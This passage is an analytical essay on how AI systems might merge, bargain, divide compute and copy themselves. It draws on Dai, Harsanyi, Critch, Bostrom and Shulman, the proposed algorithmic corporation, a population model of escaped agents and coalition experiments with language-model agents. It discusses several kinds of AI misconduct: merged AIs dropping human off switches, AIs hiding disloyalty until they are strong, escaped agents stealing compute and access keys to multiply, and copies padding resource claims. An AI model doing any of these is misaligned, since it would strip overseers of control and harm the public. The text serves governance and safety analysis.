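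Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on "agency costs", the losses that occur when managers and employees serve themselves instead of the owners. Two AI systems might avoid both problems by building a successor together. If they built it correctly, it would have no private interests, and they would need to check its goals only once, during construction. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving which program an existing AI is running. He therefore suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent.

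The case for such a merger so far consists of theorems about ideally rational agents and arguments about what future systems could do.

### Why a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that explains the form of Dai's proposal. The theorem assumes that the successor ranks gambles by their expected utility and respects what its makers agree on. If both makers are indifferent between two gambles, so is the successor, and if one of them prefers a gamble and the other has no objection, the successor prefers it too. Harsanyi proved that such a successor must maximise a weighted sum of its makers' utilities.

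Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a short derivation for two people, which works equally well for two AI systems. Measure each party's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Let U(a, b) be the successor's utility when A's utility is a and B's is b, with U(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

- On heads A gets a and B gets b. On tails both get 0.
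- On heads A gets a and B gets 0. On tails A gets 0 and B gets b.

Either way, A has an even chance of a and B has an even chance of b. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the successor must be too, which means that U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b). A is also indifferent between getting a for certain and a gamble that gives it its best outcome with probability a and its worst otherwise. It follows that U(a, 0) = a · U(1, 0), and the same reasoning applies to B. Writing w_A for U(1, 0) and w_B for U(0, 1) gives

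U(a, b) = w_A · a + w_B · b.

A real successor would probably meet Harsanyi's conditions only roughly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that small violations have little effect. If the successor's departures from its makers' shared preferences stay within a limit ε, its utility function differs from a weighted sum of theirs by at most ε/2.

### How bargaining sets the weights

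The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A successor that ignored B completely would still be efficient, in the sense that nobody could make B better off without making A worse off, but B would never agree to build it. *Gains from trade* describes a project at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that looked for a single correct way to resolve negotiations. A weighted sum seemed to be the right form, but every method of choosing the weights had problems.

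One candidate is Nash's bargaining solution. Suppose A wants a library and B wants a clinic. If they merge, their successor will have 100 units of money to spend. Each party's utility is the square root of the amount spent on its project, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. If the talks fail, they will spend most of their resources guarding against each other, and only 25 units will go to the library and 4 to the clinic. Their fallback utilities are therefore 5 and 2.

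With x spent on the library, the product that Nash's solution maximises is

(√x − 5) · (√(100 − x) − 2).

It is largest at x = 64, where A's utility is 8 and B's is 6. A gains 3 and B gains 4.

A successor that maximises w_A√x + w_B√(100 − x) divides the money so that the two square roots are in the same ratio as the weights. To get 64 for the library and 36 for the clinic, the parties must set the weights in the ratio 8 to 6, or 4/7 for A and 3/7 for B. The party that gains less has the larger weight, and the weighted gains are equal, since 4 · 3 = 3 · 4. Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, credits Shapley with showing in 1969 how weights connect Nash's solution both to maximising a sum and to equalising gains.

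With equal fallbacks, each project would get 50. A's project gets 14 more because A's fallback is stronger, so A has a reason to exaggerate its fallback. If A convinces B that its fallback utility is 7 instead of 5, the library gets about 75.

Copying would matter more if the parties skipped the bargaining and gave every agent that joined the same weight. A could start two copies of itself before the merger, so that three agents wanted the library and one wanted the clinic. With weights of 3 to 1, the library gets 90 and the clinic 10. B might still accept, because its utility would be √10, or about 3.2, which is more than its fallback of 2. Bargaining between A and B prevents this, as long as A's copies don't improve A's fallback or join the talks as separate parties.

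### When only one goal can succeed

Two projects can share money, but some pairs of goals allow no compromise. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and another that succeeds only if at least 60% becomes staples. At most one of them can succeed, and they could both fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or by converting half each.

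Suppose a paperclip-maker and a staple-maker could merge into a successor with a 90% chance of success if it made paperclips and 80% if it made staples. If it weighted both goals equally, it would always make paperclips. The staple-maker would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that chose by coin toss, which would give them chances of 45% and 40%. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Dai concluded that the two might agree to merge only into a successor that is irrational under standard decision theory.

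The parties can avoid this if they toss the coin themselves and build a successor for whichever goal wins. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) models a jointly owned machine that can do something similar. It can choose at random between two plans before it receives any information, then follow the chosen plan permanently. The loser will regret the deal as soon as the coin lands, so the arrangement works only if the loser can't back out.

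### When the parties disagree about the facts

Dai first suggested averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their goals. In his second message, he gave an example where this fails. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would make an attempt, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A successor with their average beliefs would give each combination only a 45% chance. An attempt would be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the successor would leave the safe alone. The two AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

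Critch showed that an efficient successor has to judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, not by an average of the parties' beliefs. It also has to shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predicted the successor's observations. In the safe example, a successor could try both combinations and use the contents for whichever party was right. Each party would then expect 2.7, as it did before the merger.

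His own example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

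No fixed weights produce this result. The robot gives the whole cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives it all to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and always cuts it in half if her weight is between these values. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these choices, but at least one person still expects no more than 20.

Critch's theorem gives the correct weights. After a series of observations, party j's weight is proportional to

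w_j · P_j(observations),

where w_j is its starting weight and P_j is the probability that its original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the machine had done. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, against 20 for cutting it in half. When the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never move and the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

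In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare this to a bet on trivia. Neither bettor cares about the answer itself, but it matters to the person who has to pay out the stakes.

The shift can be large. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the successor then makes 20 observations, each of which A had considered 60% likely and B 50% likely. A's weight is now 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times B's, which gives A 97% of the total. The merger has become close to a takeover by A, under a rule that both parties would have agreed to in advance because each trusted its own beliefs.

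The result applies only if the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would do better to buy his information than to bet against him. Critch also assumes a clear boundary between the machine and the world, an assumption he calls highly inappropriate when the machine may be copied or simulated. He warns that without a better model, the parties might give the machine a policy that others could exploit through extortion.

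### The first pair to merge

In the 4-3-2 council with a quota of 5 and a prize of 90, the core is empty, so the member left out can always break up a pair by offering one of its members more.

An irrevocable merger prevents this, as the merger of B and C did earlier. Suppose A and B build a successor that holds their 7 votes, and neither can withdraw. With two players left, the core contains exactly one division, in which the successor gets 90 and C gets nothing. The same happens if either of the other pairs merges, so the outcome depends on which pair merges first.

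Before any merger, each member expects 30 if every pair is equally likely to form and partners share equally, because it has a 2/3 chance of getting 45. If A and B are the first pair to discuss merging and their talks fail, they return to that position. By merging, they gain 90 − 60 = 30 between them, and Nash's bargaining solution gives each an extra 15, for a total of 45. Equal weights alone don't guarantee this division. If A and B value every unit of money equally, the weighted sum is the same however the successor splits the 90, so they have to specify the split in its goals.

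The race also discourages careful checking. Let q be the risk that the successor is secretly built to give a party nothing. Merging immediately is worth (1 − q) · 45 to that party, while breaking off the talks is worth 30, so it will accept any risk below 1/3. If it expects the other two to merge while it is still checking, it will accept almost any risk.

Even after an irrevocable merger, the merged system can be outvoted if new voters can be added. If C can still start copies with two votes each, four instances again give it a majority.

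### When everyone would merge

Dai's prediction of a single agent requires that A and B have a reason to admit C. With a fixed prize of 90 they have none, so C has to add to the prize. Suppose any pair can still take 90 without the third member, but all three together can earn V. The core is empty until V reaches 135, the smallest total that can give every pair at least 90.

That may not be enough to make all three merge at once. A and B can merge first and then bargain with C. Their successor can get 90 without a deal, so a deal with C adds only V − 90, which Nash's solution splits equally between the successor and C.

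| Total if all three cooperate | All merge at once: each member | A and B merge first: A and B each | A and B merge first: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 270 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 360 | 120 | 112.5 | 135 |

When V is above 90, C eventually joins, but on worse terms than A and B if V is below 270. At 150, for example, the core contains an equal division of 50 each, yet A and B still do better by merging early. Above 270, a pair that merges first ends up worse off. The pair can take relatively little on its own, so it loses more by giving up one of its two vetoes than it gains by merging first. This is the joint-bargaining paradox again.

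Fear of exclusion could also lead all three to merge, even when C adds nothing to the prize. Suppose each member's utility is the square root of its money. A guaranteed 30 then gives a utility of about 5.5, while a 2/3 chance of 45 gives an expected utility of about 4.5. All three would prefer an equal merger to the race. But any two could still abandon the plan and take 45 each, so the members would have to commit at the same moment or ban mergers of two.

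Bostrom and Shulman write that better coordination within small groups can make coordination in the larger group harder, as when companies form a cartel and then use it to resist regulation. Strong coordination in the larger group can also suppress the smaller groups.

### An AI that enforces a treaty

Agents can commit themselves without giving up their separate goals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce a permanent agreement. A treaty bot could apply terms that require judgement, which are hard to write into a legal contract. In the council, a bot that cast A's and B's votes together and gave each of them 45 would exclude C as effectively as a merger. A bot appointed by all three could instead prevent any pair from making a separate deal.

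Two parties that distrust each other also have to trust the bot. Bostrom and Shulman consider two ways to achieve this:

- The parties build the bot together and make it understandable to both. This fails if either party can't detect a hidden flaw that the other has introduced.
- The less capable party designs the bot, and the more capable one inspects and accepts it. This fails if the less capable party can't design a bot that is good enough for the job.

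Many treaties would need a bot with at least human-level intelligence. If one party is far behind the other, it may be unable to design such a bot or to find a hidden flaw in one, so both methods could fail where the weaker side most needs protection. A trusted third party might help, but there may not be one. Dai raised this problem for minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals to match. Groups of such minds might keep combining until only two groups remained, with no third party left to verify a deal between them.

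Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. AI could help parties reach agreement by correcting biased estimates, such as a military rival's exaggerated view of its own strength. But some talks fail because a party gains by threatening to walk away, and an AI that reliably enforces a treaty doesn't settle who should get the larger share.

### Could real systems merge?

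Harsanyi's theorem requires a utility function from each party. Current language models have no explicit one, and whatever goals they have are encoded somewhere in billions of parameters. Advocates of merging reply that the parties wouldn't need to write their goals down. They might isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, or negotiate over how a successor should behave. Competition might also favour systems whose goals are easy to separate and combine. Nascimento's result offers some support because it holds under small departures from Harsanyi's conditions, but it still assumes that each party has a consistent utility function.

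Checking the successor may be no easier than reading the original agents' goals. Dai claims that verification is simpler during construction. This is plausible for a program that both sides write line by line, but much less so for a neural network, because its goals result from training and nobody can yet reliably read them from its parameters.

Copying adds another difficulty, because even if B can verify the successor, it can't easily verify that A has shut down every copy of itself. A hidden copy with A's original goals could go on working against B. This matters little if A has transferred its money and votes, because the copy has nothing to bargain with. But if every new account gets a vote, A could join the merger and still keep a copy that competes with it.

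In the 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai raised a problem for human control. Suppose people can shut down or change one AI, and any successor it builds, but not another AI. If the two merge, the second AI gives those people power over its own share if the successor keeps the off switch, and they lose control of the first AI if it doesn't. Dai thought this would seemingly make a merger impossible, even between two correctable systems that answer to people in different ways. Correctable systems would then be at a disadvantage if merging brings a large advantage. In the council, B and C could merge while A's owner was still refusing to give up the off switch.

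A's owner would see that refusal as the safeguard working as intended. A limited treaty could preserve the safeguard. For example, A could cooperate on one prize while its owner kept the right to shut A down and pay a penalty. Such a treaty would bind A less tightly than a merger, so B might still prefer C as a partner.

In the same post, Dai disputed Robin Hanson's hope that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai argued that AIs able to merge their goals would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so people couldn't count on those laws to protect them.

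Critics answer that coordination improves by degrees. Today's systems can't merge, and future ones will probably differ in how well they coordinate. Power would then concentrate gradually, and people could notice the harm and respond before any group of AIs acted as a single agent. In the meantime, separate agents with different goals would still have reasons to use laws and trade, because even the powerful usually lose more by fighting.

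That seems reasonable to expect in an economy where slightly better coordination brings slightly higher profits. It is less reassuring for the council, where a small improvement could make the first merger possible and immediately give one pair the whole 90.

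## Dividing compute and money when the number of claimants can change

The first pair to merge in the council took the whole prize because a majority could shut out the third member. Organisations often divide computing time or money by formula rather than by vote, so a majority can't shut anyone out. A party may still gain by splitting or merging, depending on the formula.

Economists call this a *claims problem*, in which several parties have claims on something and there is too little to satisfy them all. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates its formal study to a 1982 paper by O'Neill, though the main rules go back to Aristotle and Maimonides. By Thomson's definition, a rule divides the full amount available and gives each claimant between zero and what it claimed.

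### Three rules for 60 units of compute

Suppose a data centre has 60 units of compute to share. A claims 60 units, and B and C claim 30 each.

- *Equal awards* gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than it claimed. Each party gets 20.
- *Equal losses* makes everyone fall short of its claim by the same amount, except that nobody goes below zero. Each party loses 20, so A gets 40 and B and C get 10 each.
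- *Proportional division* gives everyone the same fraction of its claim. The fraction here is a half, so A gets 30 and B and C get 15 each.

The table shows what happens if A splits its claim into two claims of 30, or if B and C merge theirs into one claim of 60. Each entry gives A's total first, then the total for B and C.

| Rule | No change | A splits | B and C merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 20 and 40 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
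| Equal losses | 40 and 20 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Proportional division | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |

Splitting helps A under equal awards because a second name brings it a second share of the supply. Equal losses divides the shortage in the same way that equal awards divides the supply, so splitting hurts A under that rule by giving it a second share of the shortage.

If A splits its claim into n equal claims under equal awards, it gets 60n/(n + 2) units, which is 50 for ten claims. B and C can do the same. If all three split until every claim is for a single unit, there are 120 claims, each worth half a unit, and A, B and C get 30, 15 and 15 units. Unlimited splitting therefore turns equal awards into proportional division, but it requires running 120 accounts.

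Under the equal-losses rule, claimants have a reason to merge before others do. B and C gain 10 between them by merging, but so do A and B. If A and B merge, they claim 90 and C claims 30, each side loses 30, and C gets nothing. The agents themselves don't have to merge, since one account can file a single claim for both and share the result afterwards.

Claimants can also manipulate equal awards without changing how many of them there are. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, give an example in which claims of 1, 3 and 3 on a supply of 6 receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second claimant transfers one unit of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone gets 2. The first two now have 4 between them instead of 3.5, and can share the extra 0.5.

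### Why only the proportional rule passes

Ju and colleagues call a rule *reallocation-proof* if no group can change the total it receives by rearranging claims among its members. For three or more claimants, proportional division is the only reallocation-proof rule that hands out the whole supply, never assigns a negative amount and gives nothing for a claim of zero.

With the supply and the sum of all claims fixed, B and C can't change their combined award by rearranging their claims, so they can't change A's award either. A's award therefore depends only on A's own claim. If B transfers its whole claim to A, their combined award stays the same, and B gets nothing for a claim of zero. A must therefore earn as much from a claim of x + y as A earned from x and B earned from y combined. Transferring a claim to someone who had none shows that a claim earns the same amount whoever holds it.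 If awards can't be negative, every unit claimed must then earn the same amount, which is the supply divided by the sum of the claims.

With only two claimants, every division rule satisfies the condition, because the two together always receive the whole supply. If claimants can split, however, one of them can split to create a third claimant, and the argument applies again. Claimants who can merge and split can also make any rearrangement possible on a fixed list, since a group can merge its claims into one and then split that claim differently. O'Neill and de Frutos had singled out the proportional rule in earlier theorems, and Ju and colleagues derive both results from their own.

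Without the condition about zero claims, other rules also qualify. One gives everyone the same amount regardless of their claims, so rearranging claims can't change anyone's award. But this works only if the list of claimants is fixed, because a claimant who can add names collects another equal share for each.

A data centre that needs to prevent only splitting, or only merging, has more rules to choose from. *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems* (Ju, 2003) characterises the rules that resist splitting and, separately, those that resist merging. It assumes that equal claims earn equal awards, that small changes in claims have small effects, and that the rule would divide the remainder in the same way if some claimants took their awards and left. Claimants never gain by splitting under the equal losses rule or by merging under the equal awards rule.

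### What proportional division costs

Proportional division preserves any inequality in the claims. A started with twice B's claim and ends with twice B's compute. If next year's claims depend on what each party earned with this year's compute, that ratio can last indefinitely, whereas equal awards would have made all three equal after one round. A newcomer with no claim gets nothing, however useful the compute would be to it.

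The rule also rewards exaggeration. If A claims 120 instead of 60, its share rises from 30 to 40, whereas under equal awards it would still get 20. Yamamoto (2024), in *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems*, studies how shops inflate their orders in this way when a supplier runs short. Combining a condition that removes this incentive with other standard conditions leads to a weighted version of equal awards. Preventing splitting and preventing inflated claims therefore lead to different rules.

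An agent that copies itself can either split its claim with the copy or add a new claim. If B splits its claim of 30 units with a copy, proportional division gives the pair 15, as before. But if the copy can file its own claim for 30, the pair gets 24. The rule works best when claims rest on something that copying can't multiply, such as money already paid in. It works badly when agents claim what their tasks need, because a new agent can always be given a new task.

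### Quotas per agent and per account

A quota gives every agent or every account the same allowance. Suppose the data centre ignores claims and divides the 60 units equally among accounts. If three customers have one account each, each customer gets 20 units. If one of them opens nine more accounts, that customer gets 50 units, just as A did by splitting its claim ten ways.

Charging for accounts helps less than one might expect. Suppose each account costs its owner the equivalent of 1 unit. If two customers have 13 accounts each, the third can do no better than open 13 as well. All three still receive 20 units, but each has spent 13 to get them. If the price doubles to 2, each customer opens seven accounts and spends 14. The higher price nearly halves the number of accounts but hardly changes what the customers spend. In general, n customers together spend about (n − 1)/n of the value of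 the whole supply, as long as accounts are cheap enough for each to want several. The data centre can refund a fee, but customers can't recover the effort they put into creating convincing accounts.

A quota per account at least removes the incentive to start more agents within the account, as with the Claude Code workflows that draw on one subscription. A quota per agent rewards customers for starting more agents. If customers receive compute in proportion to what they pay, they gain nothing by adding agents or accounts, but those who can pay the most get the most compute.

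### A basic income when recipients can copy themselves

A basic income pays everyone the same amount regardless of what they have, which the condition about zero claims rules out. In a fixed population, people still can't gain by rearranging income among themselves. Ju and colleagues show that a scheme for redistributing income is reallocation-proof, and never lets anyone gain by giving income away, only if it combines a flat tax with fixed payments to each person. Under a progressive tax, a high earner can save tax by shifting income to a low earner. A basic income funded by a flat tax meets these conditions as long as nobody can add people to the list of recipients.

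Any universal safety net eventually depends on how fast the population grows. Bostrom and Shulman think that with digital minds, a basic income would require limits on reproduction almost from the start.

Suppose a fund pays out 100,000 a month, shared equally among 1,000 digital recipients who each cost 20 a month to run. Each receives 100 and has 80 left after running costs. Making a copy gives the maker another share for an extra 20 a month, so copying is profitable as long as a share is clearly above 20. If everyone copies freely, the number of recipients rises to nearly 5,000, and running them uses almost the whole fund. If the fund instead guarantees 100 to every recipient, its costs have no upper limit. Ten rounds in which everyone makes one copy would raise the monthly bill from 100,000 to 102.4 million.

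Paying each controller once, like giving each controller one vote, removes the incentive to make copies for extra payments, but it can leave copies without enough money to run. A controller with ten copies would receive 100 a month but need 200 to run them. Bostrom and Shulman want to regulate AI reproduction partly to prevent the creation of minds that won't have adequately good lives. Requiring whoever starts a copy to pay for its upkeep would provide for the copy without drawing on the fund.

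Another method is to fix the list of claimants at a certain date. One minimum share that Bostrom and Shulman suggest would leave "incumbent humanity" in control of a significant fraction of all accessible resources, for example 10%, distributed broadly. A group defined by who already exists can't enlarge its share by copying. But anyone who arrives later depends on the remaining 90% or on the generosity of those on the list.

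Some assets are copied along with their owner instead of being divided. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies might depend for income on intellectual property that every copy contains. Any one copy could then sell the property that they all depend on, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may need to restrict such sales.

### The algorithmic corporation

All these methods need a list of claimants that is hard to pad. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Arbel and colleagues designed it to assign responsibility for harm, but a data centre or a fund could also treat the A-corp as the claimant.

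The A-corp is meant to solve two identity problems. The first, *thin identity*, is how to connect each AI action to a human who can answer for it. The second, *thick identity*, is how to sort AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can influence the AIs themselves. Arbel and colleagues think the law must solve both, because owners may be abroad or bankrupt, and even a careful owner can't foresee everything an agent does. They compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for a murder by an employee but couldn't punish the employee.

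An A-corp would act through a digital certificate. When the owner sets it up, one or more AIs receive a secret key that gives them full control. A keyholder can issue weaker keys, called tokens, with limits on time, purpose and amount. One instance might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check a token against a public register before accepting a payment, and the record would link the token to the A-corp and the A-corp to its human owners.

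The technology for this exists, and websites already prove their identity in a similar way. But a valid certificate shows only that someone used the key. If an attacker stole the key, the law would still treat the attacker's actions as the A-corp's own. Arbel and colleagues accept this because it gives keyholders a strong reason to be careful, and no one else has to investigate which AI was behind a payment. The exposed access keys at Moltbook show how badly a stolen key could hurt the owners.

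A voluntary register would also be incomplete. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its credentials beforehand, and some businesses would rather not know whom they deal with. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose eventually requiring AIs that act in public to use a registered A-corp, and requiring businesses to check the AIs they deal with, as banks must check their customers.

The register would identify owners, but it wouldn't limit each owner to one A-corp. A rule that paid every A-corp equally would give owners a reason to split one A-corp into several, just as paying every account equally gives them a reason to split accounts. Limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour as the default, adds another reason. Suppose an A-corp with assets of 100 runs ten risky projects, and one of them causes damage of 50. The victims can recover all 50. If the owner had put each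 project into a separate A-corp with assets of 10, the victims could recover only 10.

Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital, and that the law could go further if necessary. They also expect registration and capital costs to discourage creating a new A-corp for every instance, and note that AT&T hasn't divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T would need people to manage each subsidiary, while AIs could do most of the paperwork cheaply, so the comparison is not very reassuring. A minimum capital requirement would be more effective, because if every A-corp had to hold 50, the ten projects would tie up 500.

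### Would scarcity sort AIs by their goals?

The register largely solves the problem of thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on what they call the resource constraint thesis. An AI needs resources to achieve any goal, above all compute, without which it can't run. If A-corps hold those resources, a keyholder will give full control only to AIs that share its goals, because any other AI could spend everything on something else. The A-corp will then behave like a single agent, and the law can influence it by threatening its property, even though no official knows how many AIs it contains.

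The argument works well for copies. An instance with a non-indexical goal, one that doesn't depend on who achieves it, could safely give its copies full control, while an instance that wanted to be the one to achieve its goal would keep the key. In a less clear case, one instance is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The first could give the second a token that only permits a narrow task, such as comparing taxi prices, and extend the permissions as trust grows. It could even hire an AI with quite different goals by letting that AI spend a little of the A-corp's money as it likes.

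Some of these steps are weak. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may not know its own goals, let alone those of another model. An AI with a short task may not care what happens to the A-corp afterward. The threat of confiscation is also limited by the A-corp's assets. An A-corp with assets of 10 has little to lose from an illegal deal worth 50 if it can spend the proceeds before a court acts.

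The AIs also have less reason to look after the money if their human owner can withdraw all the profits. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might find it worthwhile to pay AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. The AIs' incentive would then depend on the owner's generosity and on whether they expect it to continue.

Shared control doesn't strictly require shared goals either. If two AIs with different goals can each spend all of a shared 90 units of money alone, each has a reason to spend it before the other does. If every payment needs approval from both, they can bargain to a split of 45 each. An A-corp run this second way could survive for years as a coalition. The law could still deter it by threatening to take money that both AIs want, but it would have two sets of goals, and its behavior might change if one AI gained more control.

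The most serious gap is that AIs can share goals without sharing an A-corp. Although scarcity gives a keyholder a reason to keep strangers out, it doesn't encourage a clan to keep all its copies in one A-corp. Copies with a non-indexical goal could run twenty A-corps and be content if any one of them succeeded. Arbel and colleagues' own example of the devoted twins shows why punishing one of the twenty would then achieve little. Common ownership might reveal the connection, but copies that work for different owners could still share a goal.

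### The argument from selection

Arbel and colleagues expect competition to correct the result when keyholders misjudge whom to trust. If two AIs with conflicting goals both have full access to an A-corp's money, each will rush to spend it, and the A-corp will run out of compute and close. In the long run, they argue, only A-corps that pursue coherent goals will survive.

How many badly organised A-corps remain depends on how quickly new ones replace those that fail. Suppose 100 A-corps register each month and half are badly organised. If a fifth of the badly organised ones and a fiftieth of the others close each month, the population settles at 250 badly organised A-corps and 2,500 others, so one in eleven is badly organised at any time. If a tenth of the others close each month instead, the share is one in three. Selection also favours whatever keeps an A-corp solvent, which may be lawful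 trade, skill at hiding offences, or a rich owner who covers the losses. A single A-corp can also do enormous harm before it fails.

### Hidden disloyalty and concentrated power

An AI might behave well for years while it gathers resources, then turn against people once it is strong enough. An A-corp could make this easier by giving the AI a legal way to become rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that it had better do so within a legal system that can monitor and confiscate them. They also think lawful wealth makes rebellion less attractive, because the AI has more to lose. Finally, other A-corps would profit from trade and a stable legal order, so they would have reason to stop one that attacked that order.

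The last reply assumes that the other A-corps want different things. If many of them run on one model that has acquired a hidden goal, they may be a single clan, and those expected to resist the attack might join it. One possible remedy, which Arbel and colleagues mention when discussing concentration of power, is for governments to require variety in how developers train models, so that AI goals don't all become alike.

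Successful A-corps might also come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will receive the returns from automation, and that without A-corps it may well be a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to displaced workers or to everyone, and a tax might discourage work less among AIs than among people, since AIs may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban AIs from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it builds a record of good conduct.

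These responses work only if people keep enough political power to use them. If A-corps earned most of the income, they or their owners would also have most of the money for lobbying. Taxing them would be easier before they become rich.

### When agents take compute without paying

Arbel and colleagues also expect scarcity to restrain AIs that escape from their developers. A copied model does nothing until someone runs it, and sellers of compute would prefer customers with a registered A-corp. But an escaped agent might steal computing time instead of buying it. Crawley and Tanaka's population model, published in October 2026, covers agents that spread this way. They might use stolen access keys, install freely available models on hacked machines, or recruit agents that are already running.

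If every agent works alone, the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks. Suppose an agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of all agents is lost during the time an attempt takes. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller.

In the cooperative version, all N agents join in one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If an attempt takes time τ, the population changes according to

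τ · dN/dt = N · [κ · p(N) − μ].

Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which the agents divide among themselves. Larger groups search further, so p(N) rises with N:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) · (N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate measured in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Growth begins once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens at a population of

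N₀ · [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

The population dies out below this number of agents and grows above it, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. A test with 16 agents would suggest that the population is safe, but it would grow above about 463 agents.

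The threshold depends heavily on β. It falls to about 86 when β is 0.07 and rises to about 13,400 when β is 0.0175. It also depends on the form of cooperation. If a shared communication channel limits a large group's useful work, the threshold may rise or disappear. If crowding makes very large groups less effective, growth may occur only within a range of group sizes, which in one example runs from about 761 to 2,610 agents.

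Crawley and Tanaka could check only part of the model against data. They used OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two tests, one of finding working attacks on known software flaws and one of difficult web searches. Their formula for p(N) fitted most of the results closely, but each curve had only three points, which many other curves would fit equally well. The tests also didn't measure whether agents could add more agents. On the software test, the fitted values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. With the other numbers from the example, these values put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near it. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled settings, and measure how the success rate changes.

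The prediction of unlimited growth also assumes that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the number already there. This makes sense if one discovery lets every agent break into a machine of its own, but less so if the group breaks into one data centre with limited room. If, in the same example, a success always adds 100 agents and a fifth of the population is lost during each attempt, the population settles at about 73.

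Per-account quotas could impose this kind of limit on agents that use stolen access keys, since each key gives access to only one account's allowance. The limit would fail if every agent could steal its own key, because the gains would again grow with the number of agents.

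## What groups of language-model agents have done

Crawley and Tanaka's threshold depends on how much agents gain by working together, which researchers can measure only by testing real agents. Other researchers have observed language models choosing partners, voting on each other's proposals and colluding against the rest of a team. Several of these experiments ran groups of agents on one model, so they provide some evidence on whether copies behave like a clan.

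### Six agents choosing their own groups

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave six agents questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3, all 2024 models. Each agent belonged to one group at a time. In every round, the agents considered whether they would rather be in another group or alone, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

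This is a *hedonic game*, in which players care only about who is in their own group. A group of k agents has the value

v = (the average, over the three skills, of its best member's score) − 0.15 · k^1.3.

The second term is the cost of coordination. Each member's payoff is an equal share, v/k. A grouping is *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather switch groups or work alone while the others stay where they are. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes for each of six ways of choosing groups.

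| How the agents chose | Stable groupings |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
| Direct question about their preference | 41.8% |
| Joining whichever group paid most at once | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Majority of several lines of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% |

The structured prompt told agents to compare the members' skills, look for gaps, and estimate results and coordination costs before choosing. It also made them more consistent, with agents repeating an earlier choice 86% of the time, compared with 64% when they answered a direct question. With the structured prompt, groupings were stable in 81.2% of episodes when every agent ran on Claude, 78.5% for GPT-4 and 62.3% for Llama. The mixed population was less stable than the all-Claude and all-GPT-4 populations but answered more questions correctly.

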